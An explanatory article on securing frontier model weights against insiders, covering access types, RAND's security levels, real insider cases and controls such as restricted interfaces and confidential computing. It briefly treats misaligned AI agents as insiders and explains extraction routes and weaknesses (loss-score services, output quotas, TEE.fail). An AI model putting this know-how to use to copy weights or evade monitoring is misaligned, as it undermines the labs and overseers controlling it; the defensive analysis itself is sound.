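# Insider and AI-agent access to frontier model weights

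## Model weights and who can reach them inside a lab

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training and that determine how it behaves afterwards. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, sometimes trillions of them, plus a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Most companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models keep the weights secret and sell use of the models.

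Labs cannot keep the weights locked away, because training continually changes them, researchers experiment on them, and a machine has to load them to answer customers. Some employees and contractors therefore work on systems that handle the weights. So do AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code and using tools, with permissions on real systems. An insider is anyone whose authorized access could harm the organization or the public, deliberately or not. The term increasingly covers AI agents too, because authorized access is what makes insider risk possible. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes this point and notes that AI models have more and more of that access.

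### Checkpoints, file sizes and what a copy is worth

A large training run can last months, so the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. A lab accumulates checkpoints of half-trained versions, the finished base model, and fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behavior, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. An earlier checkpoint may have most of the finished model's abilities but few of its restraints, so it is worth protecting even if no customer ever uses it.

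Developers of closed models rarely publish file sizes, so the best guide is models that anyone can download. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the Chinese model Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters (weights), at 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Its successor has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each, which explains why the files grew by only about 63 percent while the parameter count nearly tripled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release of another model of Kimi K2's size. It would need 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight or half a terabyte at 4 bits, and any of these models would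 fit on a portable drive.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Those prices are old, and a model the size of Kimi K3 still needs a group of AI chips with well over a terabyte of combined memory. But people can rent such chips, and running a model still costs far less than training it.

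The copy also lacks the safeguards of a commercial service, where filters screen questions and answers and the developer keeps records and can close abusive accounts. Those safeguards run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the file. The model's trained habit of refusing is in the weights, so it is copied with them, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, warned that whoever steals the weights can remove that training. The developer also can't recall a copy once it is out.

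### Five kinds of access

"Access to the model" can mean at least five things, and permission for one need not bring the others.

1. Querying: the user sends text and receives the model's output. Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and these leak a little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an analyst can use them to work out details such as a model's size.
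2. Fine-tuning through a service: the user supplies training examples, and the developer's servers do the training and keep the resulting weights. The user can change a version of the model quite deeply without ever holding the file.
3. Reading or copying the weights, which makes everything else on this list possible somewhere outside the lab.
4. Replacing them. This takes permission to write to the place from which the lab's software loads its models, and it does not require reading anything.
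5. Administering the systems that hold them: the machines, accounts, encryption keys and access rules. An administrator may have no right to open the weights and still be able to grant that right to someone, including themselves.

For this last reason, RAND defines "sensitive interactions" broadly to include direct access to the weights, work on any code that can access them, and changes to configuration files that affect the system's security.

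These powers are also less separate than a list suggests. A lab can build a restricted interface, meaning software or hardware that lets a person run or train a model without being able to read or copy its weights. But the interface protects the weights only if repeated use can't extract them. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which is harmless if called once but can copy all the weights if called often enough.

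People who write about outside testing of models classify access by how much a tester can see. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. Fine-tuning is hard to place on that scale. Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with source code and training data. Both schemes serve evaluators, who have little reason to replace a lab's weights or administer its servers, but those two powers matter a great deal when classifying insiders' access.

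### Theft and tampering

Read access to model weights allows theft, and write access allows tampering. Theft is a loss of confidentiality that leaves the lab's own copy unchanged and in service, so the harm comes from what someone does with the stolen copy elsewhere. Tampering is a loss of integrity, because the lab and its customers go on using a model that someone has altered.

A defense against theft can be useless against tampering. An egress limit, for instance, caps how fast data can leave a protected computing environment, but it does not prevent someone from swapping one checkpoint for another inside that environment, since no data leaves. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the value of egress limits even against theft. A lab can check for tampering by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one it recorded when it approved the model. This works well for a finished model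 but much less well during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare against.

The 2024 RAND report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and expressly excludes integrity. But it recommends comparing security software against a protected master copy, and adds that labs could extend this method to integrity more broadly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further, with a design for facilities that protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of weights. Thiergart explains the shift in attention with a forecast about incentives, not a record of incidents. A rival with an equally good model would have no reason to steal another lab's, but could still gain from sabotaging it, especially once labs depend on their models for AI research and losing a few weeks could decide who leads.

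### Who needs what, and where

RAND names five environments in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, the service offered to the public, and another organization's premises. It does not list which jobs need access in each environment, but this mostly follows from the work done there.

During training, the running job constantly reads and writes the weights, but the people involved need less access. Researchers choose the data and settings and start runs. They can do this through the approved process (the lab's authorized, recorded and reviewed route for training, changing and running models) without opening a checkpoint as a file. Infrastructure engineers need more access than researchers because they keep thousands of chips working and restart failed runs from saved checkpoints. They usually end up with administrative control, and often with write access.

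Restricting access to weights is most disruptive in the research environment, which covers fine-tuning and other experiments on large trained models. RAND judges that most uses of weights do not require free read access, but acknowledges that many existing workflows provide it, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND suggests that labs seeking to resist insiders let at most 100 people run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Its experts disagreed on whether limits that low are necessary or workable.

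AI agents also work in this environment. An agent that runs fine-tuning experiments needs roughly the same permissions as the researcher it works for. If it runs under that researcher's account, it gets all of the researcher's permissions, including those it doesn't need. In 2026 OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for research jobs that execute model-written code, with network controls meant to keep a compromised job from reaching the internet or other internal systems.

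*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Nearly everyone at the company can work by querying the system, without access to its weights. But the users may include AI systems, and staff may use a model on the company's own research code, possibly including the code that handles its weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists both insider threats and weight exfiltration (unauthorized transfer out of the systems meant to hold them) among the risks of internal use. It also says that an internal model is probably no easier for outside attackers to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

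Customers of the public service query the model, and some fine-tune it through the developer's interface. Engineers administer the serving machines, often in data centers that belong to a cloud provider. The provider's staff need to repair hardware and manage the systems underneath the developer's software, but they don't need to read the weights. Encrypting stored files protects the weights if a technician steals a disk, but the chips must work on decrypted weights, which whoever controls the machine could read. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data while a processor works on them, is meant to prevent this. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step but thought it was not ready for production. RAND accepts ordinary cloud data centers at its lower security levels, but suspects that standard cloud service cannot meet the requirements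 of the higher ones.

A developer gives up most direct control over its model weights when they are held on another organization's premises. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. According to an article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The laboratory's administrators then looked after the machines, and OpenAI had to rely on the laboratory's vetting and controls.

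Some groups work in several environments. Security staff need logs, keys and the power to revoke access. They do not need the weights themselves, but someone who writes the access rules can also weaken those rules. Contractors' access needs vary. A person hired to rate a model's answers only needs to query it, while a contract engineer on the training cluster may need the same administrative rights as an employee. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or agent gets only the permissions that the current task needs, so these two contractors would get quite different permissions.

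Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are mostly limited to querying them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes their access as often limited to black-box use and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have deeper access because queries alone can miss dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that this creates more opportunities for theft and tampering. They propose an interface that exposes some of a model's internals without handing over the parameters, along with measures such as temporary accounts that expire automatically.

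### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of weight security now use the scale from the 2024 RAND report. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists and 2 insider-threat specialists, and reviewed published accounts of real attacks. It defined five classes of attacker by resources and skill, then compiled 38 ways to gain access to weights and asked the experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The report assigns a defense against a given attack to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack. RAND stresses that the scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed more at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

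| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attempts by experienced hackers | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights |
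| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on data output built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It offers the levels as a calibration tool, not a standard.

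SL3 is the first RAND security level meant to resist insiders. The SL2 threat model excludes them, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise places them among the most significant risks for weight theft. A lab could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still lack effective defenses against an engineer who copies a checkpoint. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs at SL3 because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the necessary measures overlap only in part. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop because they have a state's resources behind them, and RAND introduces its advanced insider program and integrity tests of employees only at SL4.

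RAND revised the report in June 2024 only to add acknowledgments, correct formatting and add to an appendix, leaving the levels unchanged. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, which a few lines of code or a brief conversation can reveal, and defines a separate set of five levels for it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a lab has reached. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working toward SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since no lab states its level publicly. If she was right, many labs were only beginning to build defenses against their own insiders.

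## Employees and contractors: known cases and vetting

Few cases of people misusing their access at AI developers are publicly known. The first two were leaks of model weights, and no one has shown that an employee of the company that trained the model was responsible for either.

### Leaks by people outside the lab

In February 2023 Meta let researchers whose applications it approved download LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, under a license that allowed only noncommercial research. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leak was public from the start, but Meta never publicly identified the person responsible. Copies stayed in circulation after Meta sent takedown requests to some of the sites hosting them. That July Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

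Meta restricted access to LLaMA's weights but intended to share them with many outsiders, so it relied on little more than an application form and a license to keep them from becoming public.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Others noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral sold only as a service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal and only suggested, half-jokingly, that the uploader credit the company. A watermark can help a developer identify a leaked copy of its model, but it can't help the developer get the copy back.

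### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer designs

The best-documented insider at an AI developer took no model weights, as far as the court record shows. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helped graphics processors run machine learning efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about Google's AI hardware, the software platform that managed it, and the models it supported. In May 2022, around the time a Chinese start-up began trying to recruit him, he started uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account. A year later he had uploaded more than 500.

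The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen secrets covered Google's custom chips, its graphics-processor systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

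Google had many of the usual protections. It limited access to the secrets to staff who needed them for their work, logged file transfers, and had software and analysts check the records for signs of malicious activity. It still noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. On December 8, two weeks after pitching his own AI company to investors in Beijing, he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything.

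Google found out about the pitch on about December 29, three days after Ding resigned. It locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and discovered the earlier uploads, the oldest of which was 19 months old. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when he was in China. The FBI searched for evidence on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

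Trial evidence showed that Ding copied the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had sworn in the affidavit that he no longer had them. If Google had searched his full history on December 8, it could have found the old uploads before he made that copy.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found insufficient evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage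 Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

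### Xuechen Li and xAI's files

Xuechen Li's access was broader than Ding's. He was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI and helped develop and train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) states that he had access to components across the company's entire technology stack. The rest of this account is mostly xAI's allegation. On July 25, 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company stock, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On August 1 he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.

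xAI found the copying on August 11, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of logs from software meant to catch exfiltration. It says that Li, with his lawyer present, then admitted to taking the files and trying to hide it. He agreed to let experts examine his accounts, but according to xAI he left out the password to the account that mattered most, which he had changed on the day the company confronted him.

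The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets but does not mention them when describing what Li copied. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li was accused in court of taking the "entire code base". Li's lawyer worried that handing over devices and passwords might incriminate Li in a possible criminal case.

Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order against Li in September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, though he could still object on self-incrimination grounds. It also barred him from any generative-AI work for OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone.

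xAI sued OpenAI as well, and lost. Lin dismissed an early version of that suit in February 2026, writing that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had stated none against OpenAI, as quoted in heise online's *No plausible claim*. She dismissed it for good in June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

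### Contractors at Anthropic's vendors

Contractors often have less access than employees, but there can be far more of them. Anthropic pays outside vendors to supply people who chat with its models and rate their answers, which helps train the models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two failures on the platforms these contractors use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes both.

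After a tip from an outsider in April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software query a model. They had used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It said that nobody took weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks.

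Anthropic caused the other failure itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use stopped those biological filters from running on any traffic through the feedback platforms and turned off the logging of suspicious messages. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the "CB-1" class of threat actors in its own risk scheme, so someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one.

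Anthropic then had a model search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about the past, though it depends on how well the model searched. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

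These contractors could use a capable model without some of its usual filters, as someone who stole the weights could. But they never had the weights themselves, so Anthropic could revoke their access.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors have charged one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, with trying to intercept conversations. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, summarizes the criminal complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television,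 and the FBI arrested him on October 9.

OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge concerns only conversations, and no court has ruled on it.

In November, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Its five sources said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

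OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protecting against insiders, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor all of its code. One of Reuters' sources said that in August, before the recorder was found, an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. This suggests that management already thought the critics were at least partly right.

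### What was lost

| What was lost | Case | Whose access | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | LLaMA, 2023 | Never publicly established | None, since the copies were public |
| Weights | Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Days after a public upload |
| Technical documents | Ding, Google | An engineer | 19 months from the earliest upload |
| Code and other files (alleged) | Li, xAI | An engineer | 17 days |
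| Use of a model | Mythos Preview | Vendors' contractors | Several weeks |
| Nothing found, but filters off | Anthropic's feedback platforms | About 50,000 vendor contractors | 11 months |
| Conversations (alleged attempt) | OpenAI recorder | An engineer with no right to use the room | A few days |

None of these cases shows an employee stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The Mistral leak is the closest case, but the leaker worked for a customer and the model was already old.

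This is somewhat reassuring, but a list like this is bound to miss the worst thefts. Both weight leaks came to light because someone published the files, and a person selling weights to a government would not do that. A lab that discovered a theft that was not public would also have commercial reasons to say little about it. Chance played a part in two of the other discoveries, as Google learned of a conference pitch and Anthropic received a tip.

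It is also unclear why Ding and Li took what they did. Weights may have been better guarded than documents, or both may have taken what was most useful to them. Ding wanted to sell computing infrastructure, for which chip designs are more useful than any model, and Li, a programmer changing jobs, may have valued code more. If usefulness explains their choices, their cases are little evidence of how well Google or xAI protected their weights.

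### Background checks and false identities

An ordinary background check covers an applicant's identity, education, past jobs and criminal record. xAI told the court that it checked employees and contractors who might access its data. Such checks can keep out people with a bad history, but neither Ding nor Li obviously had one. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and Li had recently finished a doctorate at Stanford.

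A government investigating someone for a security clearance goes much further than a private company does. It can interview acquaintances, examine debts and foreign contacts, and keep checking for as long as the person holds the clearance. A company has less legal power to investigate applicants, and most of them would object to such intrusive checks.

State-backed applicants may also lie about who they are. Before its stock listing, Anthropic told investors that applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation). The best-known scheme is North Korea's, which places remote IT workers in Western companies, chiefly to earn money for the government. In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had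 hired one of these workers. He passed four video interviews and a background check by using an American's stolen identity, and the company noticed only when his new laptop began loading malware.

A background check on a stolen identity finds no problems because the record belongs to someone else. Meeting the applicant in person and inspecting original documents is more effective. Requiring people who handle weights to work on site also helps more than a background check, though the lab loses some good remote candidates.

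Labs usually rely on vendors to vet contractors. Properly vetting 50,000 people who each do a few weeks of rating would be very expensive, and it may be cheaper to assume that some are hostile and limit what any of them can access. Anthropic erred by combining light vetting with unusually permissive access.

### Noticing changes after hiring

Most of the problems in these cases arose after hiring. Insider-threat programs are meant to address such problems by combining information from security staff, managers and human resources, so that someone can notice when a trusted person's circumstances or behavior change.

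The Ding case shows why pooling information helps. Ding had an undisclosed job as chief executive of another company, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China, and Ding was uploading files. Each fact could be found, but in a different place. Once Google had a reason to look, it put most of the story together in about a day.

Alfozan allegedly left a similar trail. According to the court filing that AsiaOne describes, he asked internal tools about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. This would have seemed less suspicious at the time than it does in hindsight, because many employees look up meeting rooms, and many at leading AI labs get calls from people starting AI companies.

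False alarms are therefore the main difficulty. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its program is certain to flag the thief but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 51 people, 50 of them innocent. Someone then has to decide whom to investigate first, and prejudice can easily influence that decision.

OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Former intelligence officers know how states approach and pressure their targets, which few software engineers do. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles in its offices, and Meta closes the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab to other employees, so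 that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

### When someone leaves

People who take files often do so shortly before they resign, so departures deserve particular attention. Companies usually end the person's access, collect their equipment and have them sign a statement that they have kept nothing. Ding and Li both signed such a statement. Ding's was false, and xAI says Li's was too.

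A signed exit certificate has legal uses. xAI sued Li partly for breaking the promises in his, and false statements in a certificate are useful evidence of intent. But a certificate is nearly useless for finding out whether someone took anything. xAI complained that it had relied on Li's certificate and let him leave without further investigation.

xAI might have caught the copying before Li left if it had reviewed his recent file transfers between his resignation on July 28 and his last day, August 1. It seems reasonable to make such a review automatic for anyone who has worked with weights, and to extend it back a year or more, since Ding's main uploads had ended seven months before Google questioned him. An automatic review would also be fairer than investigating only the people a manager distrusts.

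### Suspicion by nationality

Two of the three engineers described here are Chinese nationals and the third is Saudi. A lab could respond by treating foreign-born staff, especially Chinese staff, as the main danger. Critics fear that security programs have this effect even when nobody intends it.

Past cases give them some support. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. When the department ended the program in 2022, Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions but that it had fed a harmful perception of bias. The Ding case revived the worry. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later threw out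 the espionage counts, the part of the case that depended on China. But in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

The practical objection is at least as strong, because labs that drove away researchers from China would lose much of their research staff, some of them to the rivals the labs fear. The think tank MacroPolo estimated in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had come from China, against 37 percent from the United States. American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

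Those who worry about espionage correctly point out that states pressure their own citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home. Ignoring this would leave the affected employees to face the pressure alone. The risk is a reason to tell staff how such approaches work and to make it safe to report one. Employees who already feel under suspicion are unlikely to report an approach.

Three people are also far too few to estimate risk by nationality, especially when investigators may look harder at some groups than others. xAI's complaint states Li's citizenship in its fourth paragraph, but the rival it named as his next employer was American. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks had no known state involvement.

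A better rule is to vet people according to their access. Everyone who can copy weights would undergo the same vetting, wherever they were born, and an investigation would start from conduct such as an undisclosed job or an unexplained transfer. Some bias would remain because people still judge which conduct looks suspicious, but it would be easier to spot, since a lab could compare how often it investigates different groups with the same access.

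### Whistleblowing

A program built to catch people taking secrets will also tend to catch people reporting misconduct, because both groups may copy documents, contact outsiders and hide what they are doing from their managers. Confidentiality terms make the overlap worse. xAI's agreement with employees covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage, and almost any serious complaint about a lab's security would contain such information.

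Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had shared a memo with board members calling the company's protection against foreign theft inadequate. He said that human resources gave him a warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist, and that OpenAI later fired him over a document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his firing. Whoever is right, an employee who heard the story might well keep quiet about a security weakness. The public knows about the years of warnings at OpenAI largely because five people talked to Reuters.

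US law gives whistleblowers limited protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued Li, protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for freedom to speak publicly if no such process exists, but accepted that companies may protect trade secrets in the meantime.

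This objection applies much more strongly to some controls than to others. A whistleblower is unlikely to need a terabyte of weights, since a few documents and their own testimony would usually be enough. A lab can therefore be very strict about copying weights with almost no effect on legitimate disclosure. But reading employees' messages, or searching the logs for whoever spoke to a journalist, deters the people who might report that the weights are badly protected. One safeguard is to require a written reason before anyone searches an employee's records, and to have the investigators report to someone other than the executives whom a complaint might name.

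## Copying weights out of the lab

Anyone who wants to take a model's weights out of a lab needs a copy they can read, a route out, and enough time to finish before somebody stops them. Central storage, encryption, restricted interfaces and confidential computing limit who can read the weights. Isolated networks remove routes out, and egress limits slow transfers over the routes that remain, which gives monitoring more time to detect a theft. Some of these controls are very effective against outsiders but do almost nothing to stop a person whose job includes opening the files.

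### Fewer copies and narrower access

At SL3, the first level meant to resist insiders, RAND wants labs to keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places. Training, research and the public service may each have their own copy, but making another full copy, for instance to set up a new data center, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. A thief will choose the worst-guarded copy, so protecting the main one well achieves little if an old checkpoint is sitting on a test server. Central storage also takes away an insider's easiest method, an ordinary file copy that nobody would question, but it doesn't stop someone with permission to open one of the remaining copies.

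Encryption by itself doesn't stop an authorized user from copying the weights either, because the lab's systems decrypt the file for anyone with permission to use it. It helps against these users only if the lab keeps the keys in a separate system that can refuse to release them.

A restricted interface goes further because users never get the file. One version offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers send text and receive tokens. For researchers who fine-tune the model, RAND suggests two more functions. The forward function takes an input in numerical form and returns the results from the model's last layer. The backward function takes the errors in those results and returns the corresponding corrections to the input. Trusted researchers could build many training methods with these two functions without seeing the weights.

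Reviewing is difficult, though, because a service can look harmless and still expose the weights. Researchers often want to score a model with their own measure, called a loss function. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a service that runs the model and returns that score.

Another version lets researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights, but limits how much data they get back. They upload code and data through one channel and receive results through another. In RAND's example, the results channel carries at most 400 kilobytes per hour. That limit suits exploratory work, since a person can read only about 100 bits per second. RAND also proposes a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts.

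That quota would let a single researcher exceed the limit RAND suggests for total output, which is 1 percent of the weights' size per year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A researcher who used the full quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year, and fifty would take out 600 gigabytes, more than a complete copy of the model at 4 bits per weight. Fifty researchers are very unlikely to conspire, and an intruder is only somewhat more likely to control all fifty accounts, but a lab that adopted the quota would still need a separate limit on total output.

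It is unclear how far any lab has moved its own researchers onto such interfaces. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its security and safety targets, lists candidate projects from February 2026, among them a pilot in which all interaction with Anthropic's models, including internal research and training, would go through software interfaces instead of raw weights. Anthropic chose two other projects, so at least some of its internal work probably still used raw weights then.

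### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights from whoever controls the machine by keeping them encrypted everywhere outside a secure area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The lab stores the weights encrypted and approves a program to run them. When a server starts that program, the processor and the AI chips produce a signed report of the software they have loaded. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each of the company's chips signs with a private key fused in at the factory, which no software can read. In a check called attestation, a separate service compares the report with the approved version. The server receives the key that decrypts the weights only if the two match.

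An administrator or a cloud provider's technician can then run the machine without being able to read what is on it. But the hardware will run any program the lab approved, including one that prints out the weights, so RAND wants the protected area to run only audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. The most important insiders are then those who can get code approved or who control the release of keys. A researcher with permission to run arbitrary code inside the protected area is hardly restricted.

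Physical access is the other weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device inserted into a server's memory connection. SecurityWeek reports that it worked against the latest protected systems from Intel and AMD, and also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's chips, which relies on those systems. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remained out of scope. A lab worried about its own data-center staff has to consider these attacks, so it still needs guards, cameras and locked racks.

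RAND's experts thought confidential computing wasn't ready in 2024, but it now slows workloads only slightly if the lab sets it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with protection on and off on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. With protection on, the throughput of a model with 229 billion parameters fell by about 1.5 percent on four chips and about 3 percent on eight. When the software was badly configured, throughput fell by 30 to 40 percent.

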